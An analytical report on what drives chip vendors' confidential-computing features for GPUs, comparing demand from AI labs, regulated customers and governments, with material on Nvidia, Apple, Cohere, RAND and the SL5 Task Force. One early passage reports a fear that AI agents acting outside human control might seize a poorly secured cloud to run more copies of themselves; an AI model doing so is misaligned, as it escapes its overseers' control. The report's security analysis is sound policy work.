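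In October Nvidia extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, which is closer to what a lab would use. It also added support for two eight-GPU servers from the new Rubin generation, HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8, and said it would build the technology into DSX OS, its data-centre software.

It is less clear where a lab can rent the bare-metal version. Sina lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as clouds that support Nvidia's confidential computing, but that support could be for any of the three versions. Google Cloud's support on its A4X Max machines is also unclear, and Nvidia described those as virtual machines in April 2026.

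Labs had reason to want protection from neoclouds in particular. GPUs were so scarce by September 2026 that *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, described supply as having "gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). A lab that needs capacity during such a shortage can't be very selective about who hosts it. On 1 September, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own lab, wrote that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity". He feared that AI agents acting outside human control would take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

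Sutskever wanted neoclouds to strengthen their own defences, with help from companies whose models are good at cybersecurity. Confidential Bare Metal instead aims to let a lab hide its weights from the provider, however weak the provider's security. It would do less against the danger Sutskever described, because agents that had seized a neocloud could still start copies of themselves on its unprotected machines. Nvidia launched it seven weeks after his post, too soon for the post to have prompted it. But the post is evidence that people who run labs were worried about the kind of host that Confidential Bare Metal is meant to protect weights from.

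### Software for chips already in use

Nvidia almost certainly did not need a new chip for the Grace Blackwell part of the launch. CoreWeave deployed a rack of the GB300 version in 2025, and by April 2026 OpenAI was using GB300 racks at Google Cloud for large-scale inference, including for ChatGPT. These racks were already running, so Nvidia's October additions to them must have been firmware, drivers, testing and certification.

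The earlier B200 release supports the same conclusion, since Nvidia could not have offered a confidential mode for that GPU unless the chip already had the necessary hardware. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked whether all Grace Blackwell chips lacked confidential computing and was told that only the GB10, a small desktop version, lacked it. A forum reply is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

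The Grace Blackwell racks may have taken longer than the B200 because of their processor. Nvidia's release for the B200 relied on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel and AMD processors. The racks use Grace, Nvidia's own Arm-based processor, so Nvidia had to protect the processor side in some other way or with other software. The Rubin servers are a different case because their chips were new in 2026, but Nvidia must have fixed the design of those chips long before October.

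The launch was mostly software, which makes the labs' influence more plausible in one respect. It came sixteen months after Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, which is too short a time to develop a new chip but long enough for Nvidia to package existing hardware in a new way. OpenAI introduced Private Inference, its service for hiding customers' data from its own staff, only weeks before the launch. These dates are compatible with influence, but timing is weak evidence for it.

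The same fact makes the launch weaker evidence of how much Nvidia values the labs' wishes. Nvidia had already paid for the silicon, since it presented Blackwell two months before OpenAI's first public appeal. The protective circuits were already in the chip, so if the labs' public requests had any effect here, it was on how Nvidia packaged and tested the hardware.

### Whom Nvidia addresses

AI labs were a new principal audience for Nvidia in October 2026. The headline of its announcement was about "Enabling Frontier Model Builders to Securely Scale Across Global Infrastructure". Nvidia's earlier explainer, *What Is Confidential Computing?*, addressed "regulated industries across healthcare, financial services, and sovereign AI" (AI that a country keeps under its own control). The company also wrote the container version's release notes for "organizations in regulated industries".

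Before Confidential Bare Metal, Nvidia had already offered its container design as a way to deploy frontier models without exposing them, and its design for virtual machines also covers "proprietary and frontier models". The product page describes a project in which Dell and SpaceXAI, the lab that makes Grok, protect model weights on Blackwell GPUs installed at businesses. In arrangements like these, the lab benefits because its model is protected, but a bank or another business buys the machines. With Confidential Bare Metal, the lab operates the machines itself.

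Nvidia probably had AI labs in mind while it was developing the product. The headline alone is only moderate evidence of this, but the product's form adds some support. Few businesses outside AI want to run an entire software stack on dedicated racks, and those few could hardly justify a separate version of the product.

That doesn't mean a lab asked for it. Nvidia names labs as users on its product page but doesn't say that any of them requested it. The only model developer Sina names as planning to adopt Confidential Bare Metal is Cohere, for its Model Vault service. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose public requests are the best known, are not on Sina's list of partners.

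### Agreements on future chips

Joint-design agreements could give labs a say in chip design. Anthropic and Amazon announced one in 2024, covering work with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design division. Amazon described the collaboration again when it announced a further $5 billion investment in Anthropic. OpenAI announced a letter of intent with Nvidia on 22 September 2025 and a binding agreement with AMD on 6 October. Nvidia's partnership with Anthropic followed on 18 November, and Anthropic (2025) called it the companies' first deep technology partnership.

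| Companies | Wording on future hardware | Aim given for the technical work | Strength as evidence of influence on chip design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | Anthropic's feedback is to "shape next-generation chip design" | Getting the most out of Trainium for Claude | Strong for design in general, because Amazon itself credits the feedback |
| OpenAI and Nvidia | "co-optimize their roadmaps" | Fitting OpenAI's software and Nvidia's products to each other | Weaker than a contract, because it is a letter of intent |
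| OpenAI and AMD | "optimize their product roadmaps" | Large-scale deployment over several generations of chips | A contract, but for sharing expertise and not expressly for joint design |
| Anthropic and Nvidia | "optimizing future NVIDIA architectures for Anthropic workloads" | "performance, efficiency, and TCO" (total cost of ownership) | Strong for access to the design |

The companies did not mention security when they announced the two Nvidia partnerships and the AMD agreement. Anthropic and Amazon also write about performance when they describe their work on Trainium. All four agreements are therefore much weaker evidence that labs influence security features than that labs influence chips in general.

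Some of the wording also describes influence in both directions. OpenAI and Nvidia planned to adjust OpenAI's models and infrastructure software as well as Nvidia's hardware. Anthropic listed the tuning of its own models before the tuning of Nvidia's architectures. A lab that rewrites its software to suit the chip is at least partly following the vendor's plan.

Amazon's statement comes closest to a vendor saying that a lab caused a design decision. It is limited evidence because Amazon described a continuing process and named no feature that resulted from it. Amazon also wrote that the feedback comes from Claude's training workloads. Annapurna's engineers could learn from such feedback where the chip was short of memory or bandwidth, but not whether a thief could read the weights. Anthropic does have a strong interest in future generations of Trainium, since it agreed in 2026 to buy chips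 up to the fourth generation and took an option on later ones.

AMD would be the natural vendor for OpenAI to press on security, because its Instinct accelerators, as elsiejang1 described them, lack a TEE of their own. OpenAI also has unusual leverage over AMD. Under their 2025 agreement, AMD granted OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as its purchases grow, provided that AMD's share price and OpenAI's deployments also reach set targets. If AMD released an Instinct chip with its own TEE, late enough for the agreement to have influenced it, that would be useful evidence that OpenAI had used its leverage for security.

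This kind of evidence would take years to appear. A chip whose design began when the 2025 agreements were signed would ship in volume in about 2028 on a fast schedule, or about 2030 on a slow one. The chips that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to install first, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and AMD's MI450, were too far along in development for the agreements to have changed their main hardware.

The companies worked together before the agreements, however, so OpenAI could have made an earlier request in private. OpenAI and AMD say their collaboration began with the MI300X, two generations before the MI450. Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had worked closely with Nvidia since its early days, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the companies had "pushed each other for a decade". Nvidia's planners could therefore have known what OpenAI wanted long before May 2024. Neither man said what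 security work, if any, the collaboration involved.

Vendors that invest in AI labs may have another reason to protect the labs' models, even if the labs don't ask them to. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and in November 2025 Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in it. If someone stole Claude's weights, these shareholders would bear part of the loss. But none of the companies gives this as a reason for a security feature. The investments can also weaken a lab's bargaining position, because the lab then depends on its supplier for money as well as chips.

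### Whether joint design has meant only speed

Those who doubt the labs' influence on security can point out that the gains cited from joint work so far are in performance. Huang expected "an order of magnitude speed up" from the work with Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic Forge ‘Dream Come True’ AI Alliance*. After months of joint engineering with CoreWeave on Vera Rubin, Nvidia reported ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per second per megawatt as on Grace Blackwell. CoreWeave is a cloud provider, so labs are not the only customers whose engineers work with Nvidia on new hardware.

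The labs' early access to hardware has a similar limit. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) describes a reporter's visit to the laboratory in July 2026, when a Vera Rubin rack was running OpenAI workloads. OpenAI was due to deploy Vera Rubin at scale in the third quarter, and the platform was already in full production, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. Tests at that stage can lead to changes in drivers, firmware and the next design, but not in the circuits of the chip being tested.

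Pressure for speed can also work against security, because the two compete for chip area and engineers' time. If a lab spends its meetings with a vendor on requests for more tokens per dollar, the vendor's security team may find it harder to get its features into the plan.

A partnership announcement that doesn't mention security is weak evidence that the companies didn't discuss it. Companies write these announcements largely for investors and the press, who care about gigawatts, and a lab has good reason not to publish the details of how it protects its weights. OpenAI's advertisement for a hardware security architect suggests that it raises security with vendors in private.

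A lab will use confidential computing only if it barely slows its work. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026) put performance with confidential computing at 98% of performance without it. That is a favourable figure, and Nvidia warns on its product page that results depend on the workload and configuration. On the same page, Nvidia credits NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, with making near-unencrypted speed possible across a whole Vera Rubin rack. Labs wanted faster connections so that they could run bigger models, and Nvidia could then use those connections to protect such models without slowing them much. Labs may therefore have helped to make confidential computing practical even where they asked only for speed.

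This reply makes it plausible that the labs have influence over security hardware, but it doesn't show that they used it. Much stronger evidence would be a named engineer at a vendor tracing a security feature to a lab's request. The closest evidence is still elsiejang1's secondhand account of the customer who prompted Nvidia's research on confidential GPUs in about 2019. That customer is unnamed and could as easily have been a bank or a cloud provider as a lab.

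## The case that regulated and privacy-minded customers move vendors' plans

Regulated customers such as banks, hospitals and government bodies must by law protect the data they hold. Nvidia and Microsoft were presenting confidential GPUs as a product for these buyers more than two years before OpenAI first asked for such chips in public. Regulated customers may also have a kind of leverage that labs lack. As far as OpenAI disclosed, it didn't depend on confidential GPUs to train its best models in 2024, so Nvidia sold it chips with or without that protection. A hospital that is barred from exposing patient records to a cloud provider won't rent a GPU without it, and the vendor loses the sale. The same is true of a company such as Apple, which has promised its users privacy and would break that promise by using an ordinary server.

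### Whom the first confidential GPUs were for

Before the H100 existed, Microsoft invited customers to a private trial of confidential virtual machines with up to four A100 GPUs, the H100's predecessor. The trial, described in *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI*, followed about a year of joint work with Nvidia. Microsoft wrote that privacy concerns about transaction data often kept banks from working together to detect fraud and money laundering. Bryan Williams, director of research at University College London Hospitals, called the privacy of patient data a major obstacle to testing AI with outside partners. Microsoft also quoted Bosch and the Royal Bank of Canada, but no AI lab.

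Microsoft's researchers gave more technical detail in *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* on 22 March 2022. They saw the need "especially in regulated industries such as government, finance, and healthcare", and they listed what a GPU would have to do. It needed a mode that isolates its memory from the host, and a root of trust that can attest to all its firmware. The driver had to encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and the hardware had to encrypt traffic between GPUs. Most of what OpenAI asked for in May 2024 is on this list, and the A100 already had a unique identity from the factory. OpenAI's post did not require encryption between GPUs, and Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs put it out of scope.

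Nvidia announced the H100 in the same month. insideHPC's *At GTC Nvidia Launches Hopper Architecture and 80 Billion Transistor GPU* (2022) reports that Nvidia said the chip would protect "AI models and customer data" and named healthcare and financial services as industries that could use it for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Protecting models was thus part of the pitch from the beginning, but the models Microsoft had in mind were often small and specialised. Microsoft's *How Azure is ensuring the future of GPUs is confidential*, published after the first H100 trial in late 2023, gives the example of a hospital that analyses X-rays with a proprietary algorithm. The algorithm's owner wants to keep it secret, just as a frontier lab wants to keep its weights secret, but a supplier of medical software is a very different customer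 from a frontier lab.

Microsoft did give some thought to labs, however. In *Confidential Computing*, a set of slides from Microsoft's Azure research group, Fournet (2024) dates the work with Nvidia on confidential H100 machines to 2020–2024. Fournet gives two kinds of secret as reasons for the work: private data, such as medical histories and transactions, and proprietary models, such as GPT-4. Fournet presented the slides in April 2024, weeks before OpenAI's post. Microsoft was also OpenAI's cloud provider, so it could have learned privately what OpenAI wanted.

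This double role makes it hard to say which group Microsoft was speaking for when it worked with Nvidia. Microsoft may even have been the unnamed customer who, by elsiejang1's secondhand account, prompted Nvidia's research in about 2019, though this is only a guess from the dates. Microsoft's researchers had proposed Graviton, a TEE for GPUs, in 2018, and the joint work began in 2020. Some of the initiative also came from Nvidia's engineers, who thought of reusing the A100's film protection for customers' data, built a prototype and then went to Microsoft for users who would try it. If the engineers had the idea first, customers helped turn it into a product but did not start it.

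When Microsoft made its H100 machines generally available on 24 September 2024, it quoted OpenAI and the Royal Bank of Canada. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) quotes Matthew Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, as saying that OpenAI had worked with Azure to test confidential inference for Whisper, its speech-to-text model. The bank planned to use the machines for its data clean room, where several parties analyse their combined data without seeing one another's. Another customer had tried a clean room for a financial institution and its subsidiaries, with billions of transactions.

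Knight's statement shows that OpenAI was trying out confidential GPUs in private while asking for them in public. But the product suited the bank better, because each machine had a single H100 and Microsoft recommended it for small and medium-sized models. That is enough to run a bank's fraud detector but not a lab's frontier model. Nvidia's post on the release, *NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Microsoft Azure Confidential Virtual Machines* (Su), opens with what "enterprises" know about protecting sensitive data.

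### What a regulated customer has to show

A lab protects its weights because it would lose a great deal if someone copied them. A regulated customer has a similar motive, but it must also satisfy outside parties such as regulators, auditors or courts. SiliconANGLE (2025), in an article on a product from Nvidia and the security company Fortanix, lists health records, financial transactions and classified information as data that organisations must protect by law.

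The law rarely names a technology, and the connection between a legal duty and a chip can be indirect. Microsoft's researchers give the example of Bosch, which trains self-driving software on video from test cars. The video shows faces and number plates, so the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires a legal basis for using it. Bosch cannot get consent from every pedestrian, but it can rely on "legitimate interest" if it shows, among other things, that no less intrusive method would achieve the same result. If Bosch processes the video in a TEE, only specified algorithms have access to the faces, which makes its case easier to argue. This is Microsoft's reading of the law, and Microsoft was selling the technology, but it does identify a duty that a hardware feature could help a customer meet.

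Regulated customers also need evidence that they can give to an auditor. A contract records the provider's promise not to look at the data, whereas an auditor can check an attestation report. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, describes this as trust "established by cryptographic proof, not by a provider's promise". The proof covers only part of what an auditor asks, because it can't show that the customer was entitled to use the data or that the approved program handles it correctly. Nvidia tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself" and that they should review the whole arrangement with their compliance teams.

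A bank that wants protection from its cloud provider gains little if the same provider runs the attestation service that checks the report. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google Cloud made Intel's attestation service available as an independent verifier for Confidential Space, its product for joint work on sensitive data. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues certificates for websites, also provides attestation independent of Google's own. Frontier labs and regulated customers both want encryption, but a lab with a large security team can run its own checks. The work on outside verifiers is therefore better evidence of demand from regulated customers than the encryption itself.

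Government buyers have further conditions. Fortanix's *How Confidential Computing Protects Government AI Missions* lists work on machines with no outside connection, data that must not cross clearance boundaries, and compliance with FIPS and FedRAMP. FIPS is a set of American federal standards that covers encryption, and FedRAMP is the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Fortanix sells to these agencies, so its list is a vendor's account of what they want, but a product must comply with both schemes before an agency can buy it.

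Labs have more reason than regulated customers to pay for protection against physical attack. A lab keeps the same weights on every server, so an attacker can steal them by breaking into just one. A bank's records pass through the server with each request, and an attacker who controls one server for an hour gets only that hour's records. A bank might therefore settle for hardware that shuts out the provider's administrators, and rely on locks and contracts for the rest.

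Regulated customers have more reason than AI labs to accept the slowdown from confidential mode. When Nvidia tested a large open model, Qwen 3.5, on its Blackwell Ultra GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. That is a small loss for a hospital that would otherwise keep its records off the GPU altogether. A lab that can run without confidential mode would lose the same few percent across its whole fleet. Regulated customers were thus a natural first market for the feature, whose early versions were slower and more limited.

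### Moving the model to the data

In the summer of 2026, a journalist asked Dion Harris, who is responsible for high-performance computing and AI solutions at Nvidia, why businesses should take an interest in confidential computing now. Harris replied that 70% of data is outside the cloud, in companies' own data centres and data stores, and that confidential computing is indispensable for using AI on that data securely (Le Monde Informatique, *Entretien Dion Harris, directeur HPC et IA pour l'industrie chez Nvidia*). He gave no source for the figure, and his focus on businesses is unsurprising given the question. Still, his answer is a vendor's account of where the demand comes from, and he began with the location of customers' data, before any mention of labs.

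Customers who cannot send their data to an outside model have to run the model where the data is kept. This creates a problem for the model's owner, because the weights then sit on a machine in someone else's building. Google, for example, lets customers run its Gemini family of frontier models on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud for other organisations' data centres. According to Computerworld's *As AI agents go mainstream, companies lean into confidential computing*, the models run on Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing and need no connection to the internet or to Google Cloud.

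On such a machine, the customer wants to keep its data from Google and any outside operator, and most of that protection comes from the data never leaving the building. Google needs the TEE to keep Gemini's weights from the customer, whose administrators control the server and could otherwise copy the model. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI*, a reference design for running frontier models in businesses' data centres, promises isolation from "privileged infrastructure operators", who in a bank's own data centre are the bank's employees.

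This arrangement is hard to secure because a customer who owns the building has unlimited time to open the server, and the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted. A machine with no outside connection also can't reach Nvidia's online service for checking certificates, so Google or the customer must provide a local substitute and keep it up to date. The product still shows how the two groups' needs depend on each other. Google puts Gemini in a bank's building only because the bank won't send its data to Google, and Google, which owns the model, then needs the weights protected there.

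Smaller developers have the same problem. Nvidia's product page describes a project in which Fortanix and the speech-model developer Deepgram run Deepgram's models on regulated customers' own premises and encrypt both the weights and the customers' audio while the models are running.

### Keeping the developer out

Cohere sells a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is meant to keep customers' prompts and responses hidden from parties including the cloud provider, anyone with access to the hypervisor, other tenants, and Cohere's own operators and support staff.

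The customer's software encrypts each prompt so that only the attested TEE can decrypt it, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Intel's service checks the attestation, and Cohere never receives the key. Customers can inspect the source code of Cohere's software for the vault and rebuild the machine's image to confirm that it matches the measurements. They still have to trust some closed-source firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform.

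Cohere acknowledges that the provider can still see when a customer sends a request, how long it is and which model it is for, and can shut the machine down. It also acknowledges that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, remain possible, as do attacks by someone with deep physical access to the chip.

The promise doesn't mention model weights. They pass through the same protected memory, so the host presumably can't read them there either, but Cohere sells the service as protection for the customer. This limits what the launch of Confidential Bare Metal can show about labs' own demands, because Cohere is the only model developer Sina names as a planned adopter, for Model Vault. Cohere may want to run Model Vault on it partly to guard its weights, but its published reason for using confidential computing is that customers want to keep their text from Cohere.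 A lab's purchase of secure hardware can therefore reflect demand from its regulated customers.

### Phones and messaging apps

Apple made a similar promise to consumers before Cohere did to businesses. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* appeared on 10 June 2024, five weeks after OpenAI's first request. It described servers that answer questions too hard for a phone, and required that a user's data never be available to anyone else, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing". Nobody may keep the data after the answer is sent, even for debugging. Apple used its own chips in its own data centres rather than wait for Nvidia or anyone else to build suitable hardware.

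Two years later Apple adopted Nvidia's confidential computing. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the service would run in Google Cloud on Nvidia GPUs, with Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple also continues to run the service on its own servers. Converge Digest (2026) attributes the change to Apple's growing need for large-scale accelerators, which it could now get from others without giving up control of the software.

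The requirements stayed the same. Besides the ban on keeping data, they include technical enforcement of every guarantee and no special access for administrators. An attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests, and outside researchers must be able to verify all of this. The user's data must stay hidden from Apple, Google and anyone else who runs the machines. The requirements do not cover the weights of Apple's models.

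Apple did not consider Nvidia's and Intel's protections sufficient. It requires that researchers be able to inspect every layer of software, including the host's operating system, whereas ordinary confidential computing leaves the host untrusted. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered machine. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation must rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so a thief with one vendor's signing key would still fail the check. An iPhone will send data only to software that Apple has approved.

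Few customers could get a cloud provider to build all that. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write for Google that the two companies jointly engineered an open-source host system specifically to support Apple's demand for transparency. They add that the advances will benefit all of Google Cloud's customers. Their account comes close to a vendor saying that it built a feature because a customer asked for it, and it is more specific than anything Nvidia or Amazon has published about security work for a lab. However, it concerns a cloud provider's software. The service runs on Blackwell GPUs, which Nvidia had presented before Apple announced the service, and nothing in the public record shows that Apple influenced the chip.

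In its post on the expansion, Nvidia treats Apple's decision as proof of a wider market, describing adoption on this scale as part of "a broader shift in AI infrastructure". It says that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations. InfoQ notes that the companies have not disclosed the capacity or the price, so the scale is unknown. The service was still a preview in the summer of 2026, and Apple was gradually adding its full set of protections.

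Other consumer platforms have the same problem. WhatsApp promises that only the sender and recipient can read its encrypted messages, and summarizing them on an ordinary AI server would break that promise. Meta's Private Processing therefore produces the summaries in a TEE. Google's comparable consumer service, Private AI Compute, runs on Google's own TPUs, so it is little evidence of demand for Nvidia's security features. Both companies also develop large AI models, so they are hard to place in a comparison between labs and other customers. In these services, though, they are protecting users' data from themselves, and the pressure comes from their promises to users.

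### Contracts instead of hardware

The argument from leverage depends on regulated customers refusing to buy without hardware protection. Banks and hospitals were using cloud services long before confidential GPUs existed. They relied on contracts, certifications and audits of the provider's procedures, and regulators generally accepted this. In 2023, Microsoft described confidential computing as an option for customers who "prefer an extra level of assurance", which suggests that the law did not require them to use it. According to the introduction to the Harris interview, the idea of locking models against tampering had attracted little interest until recently.

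In the slides for *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind*, a talk at the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit, Mishra (2026) concedes that cloud providers have strong controls and excellent compliance, and that there is no evidence of routine abuse. But a provider's hypervisor can still technically read a customer's memory, and Mishra calls this the question that "regulators are starting to ask". If regulators were only starting to ask in 2026, their questions can't explain why Nvidia included confidential computing in a chip it announced in 2022.

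At least one supplier says its customers refused to move to the cloud without confidential computing. Lugani and Narjala quote Olivier Richaud, vice-president for platforms at Symphony, which provides software to financial institutions, as saying that moving such customers to a cloud service "would have been impossible" without it. Google published the quotation to promote its product, but the claim is specific and Symphony would know. The claim probably concerns CPUs, because Symphony uses Google's Confidential Space, and Google made support there for Nvidia's H100 generally available only in the announcement that contains the quotation. The quotation is therefore good evidence that some financial customers insist on confidential computing, but weaker evidence that they insisted on it for accelerators.

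Contracts also work better when a customer has to trust only one provider. A bank that stores its own records in the cloud can audit and sue that provider. A clean room holds data from several organisations, perhaps competitors, and each would have to trust all the others as well as the host. Most of the early customers Microsoft quoted wanted something like a clean room. University College London Hospitals wanted to test algorithms with outside partners, and the Royal Bank of Canada spoke of new business that had been impossible a few years before. The leverage argument holds for these new uses, which confidential computing made possible and contracts had not, but it is much weaker for the cloud business that banks and hospitals already did.

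The Bosch example suggests that this could change. If a company must show that no less intrusive method would do, a contract that satisfied a regulator in 2020 may no longer be enough once confidential GPUs are cheap and easy to rent. Demand from regulated customers would then grow because vendors had already built the feature. That demand would give vendors a good reason to keep improving it, but would not explain why they first built it.

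## The case that government or shared standards are needed

Several security researchers, some of them close to the labs, conclude that chips able to protect secrets from an intelligence service with physical access to the server will not arrive in time unless governments help pay for them or buyers agree on what to ask for. Customers such as banks and AI labs give vendors little reason to build these chips. A bank may be satisfied with an accelerator that shuts out the cloud provider's administrators, and in 2024 OpenAI was training its best models without relying on even that protection.

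### The cost of a theft

Although companies protect their secrets without being told to, Nevo gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* why AI labs would protect theirs too little. The first is that a lab bears only part of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. The second is that a lab that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't. Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, pointed to the labs' commitments as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned only the second of RAND's five security levels for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for comparable models.

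This is a better explanation for labs spending too little on security than for labs ignoring it. A lab loses a great deal if a competitor copies its model, so it has its own reasons to pay for protection against criminals and dishonest administrators. The shortfall should be greatest for protections against state-backed attackers, which are the most expensive, because much of the harm from such a theft would fall on people other than the lab's shareholders and customers.

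Coordination is also a problem, because a vendor has to settle a chip's security hardware before tape-out and can't build a different chip for each lab. A common specification would help, but NIST, the US standards agency and the obvious body to write one, had not done so. As elsiejang1 points out, NIST's series on hardware-enabled security covers trusted execution environments (TEEs) on processors and in virtual machines, but not on accelerators. NIST last updated its confidential-computing guidance in February 2023, five months before Nvidia shipped the feature for GPUs.

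### RAND's sealed device

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with about thirty people from AI labs, the security industry and national security agencies. The interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic security systems are needed and that confidential computing is the next strategic step. RAND thought the labs could adopt it soon, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

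From SL4 upwards, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because state-backed attackers are likely to know of unpublished flaws. It also calls for audits of the source code behind all hardware, and identifies GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap.

For SL5, RAND recommended a device that nobody had built. It resembles a hardware security module, a sealed box that uses a cryptographic key without releasing it. RAND's version would hold the model's weights, answer users' requests and permit limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Ordinary confidential computing relies on the approved program being written so that it never outputs the weights. RAND's device would also enforce that limit in hardware, and an enclosure would protect it from physical attack.

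A vendor could not have built this device from RAND's description. RAND didn't specify how several devices would share a model, how they would keep their copies of the weights synchronized during training, or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the results of fine-tuning. It also called for an enclosure meeting "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, an American federal standard with only four levels.

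RAND wrote its report for AI companies and did not cover the role of governments, but it concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Two years later RAND was more optimistic about securing facilities that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that an operator could build such a facility to SL5 with existing technology. Data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, would connect strictly separated parts of the system, and engineers would prove mathematically that the critical components behave as designed. The operator would have to accept limited connectivity, software that rarely changes and tight control over who enters. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

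The 2026 design weakens the claim that SL5 has to wait for new chips, at least for a few government sites. It is of little help to a lab that serves millions of users from rented servers or puts its model in a customer's building, where the chip has to provide more of the protection.

### A draft standard for SL5

The most detailed demand on chip vendors comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 to make Security Level 5 (SL5) achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include chip providers and decision-makers from AI labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

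The main example is a lab whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a lab would keep its most valuable models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in enclaves that run only tested and signed code, and the links out of those enclaves would be too slow to copy a whole model in any useful time.

Even inside those walls, Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that doesn't rely on the computer around it. Besides the factory-made identity key and attestation that Nvidia's GPUs already have, the chip would need control over its own memory. It would cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data and restore it only after encrypting the output. Accelerators that share a model would authenticate one another directly and encrypt everything they exchange. Tamper protection would cover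 the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust. Nvidia's Blackwell falls short because it still relies on a TEE in the host's processor and Nvidia does not promise protection against physical attack.

The draft includes a threat that does not appear in OpenAI's 2024 post, which is that an attacker might combine individually authorized operations in an order that leaks the weights. To prevent this, the accelerator's firmware could attest to the whole sequence of tasks, as in a research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the lab could merge the operations into larger programs that engineers have checked for leaks in advance, which is more work for the lab but needs nothing from the chip vendor.

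These requirements are much closer to something a vendor could build than the labs' public statements are. They also have the buyer test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to check whether the host can read protected memory, whether attestation works and whether the chips reject unsigned firmware. But the draft leaves each organisation to decide, based on its own risk assessment, how much physical tampering a chip must survive.

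The draft is voluntary and relies on labs to write the features into their purchase contracts and to approach vendors while a chip is still in design, since a lab can't gain influence over a roadmap "retroactively". A vendor that started a design when the draft appeared would ship in volume in late 2028 or early 2029 on a quick schedule, and in 2030 or 2031 on a slow one, so the draft can't have influenced the hardware of any chip on sale in 2026. The task force's target is achievable only if a vendor started almost at once, and the draft lists the timely supply of suitable accelerators among its open questions.

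The task force also has closer ties to the labs than the phrase "shared standards" suggests. The people it thanks include the heads of security at OpenAI and several Anthropic staff, including the deputy head of security. Three of the people it thanks also advised RAND in 2024. The list, which was not final and does not imply endorsement, includes nobody from Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. For chips, the draft is best understood as a way for labs to ask for the same thing at the same time. Its case for government help concerns other matters, mainly vetting staff, which private companies may be unable to do well enough, and obtaining encryption equipment that is available only to governments and their contractors.

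### Research money, purchasing rules and permits

Nevo wants the US government to supply the security that the market will not. Government agencies have technology for resisting tampering and suppressing the electromagnetic signals that computers leak, but they have been reluctant to share some of it. Nevo proposes that the government license or release it to chip companies and pay part of the cost of adapting it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation would fund confidential computing and protection against physical attack until the technology had worked outside the laboratory. The government would then build small secure data centres and later full-sized ones, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

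The aim is to have the tools ready without forcing labs to use them immediately. This lowers the vendor's development cost but doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy the finished chip.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Nevo's essay, made related proposals in August 2026. IFP mainly wants technology for verifying that companies and countries keep agreements about AI, and it lists stronger versions of Nvidia's confidential computing as one candidate. IFP says one current AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, which most researchers who want to try breaking the hardware can't afford. It proposes that a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy lend out test machines. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams agree on rules for using their chips and win prizes for cheating undetected or for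 proving that another team cheated.

By mid-2026 the US government had taken up parts of this agenda, though companies remained free to decline. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to work with willing companies on securing data centres and on security research that the private sector could not do alone. It also directs the Department of Energy to support new high-security computing facilities. Horizon's summary describes no requirement for chip vendors to add features.

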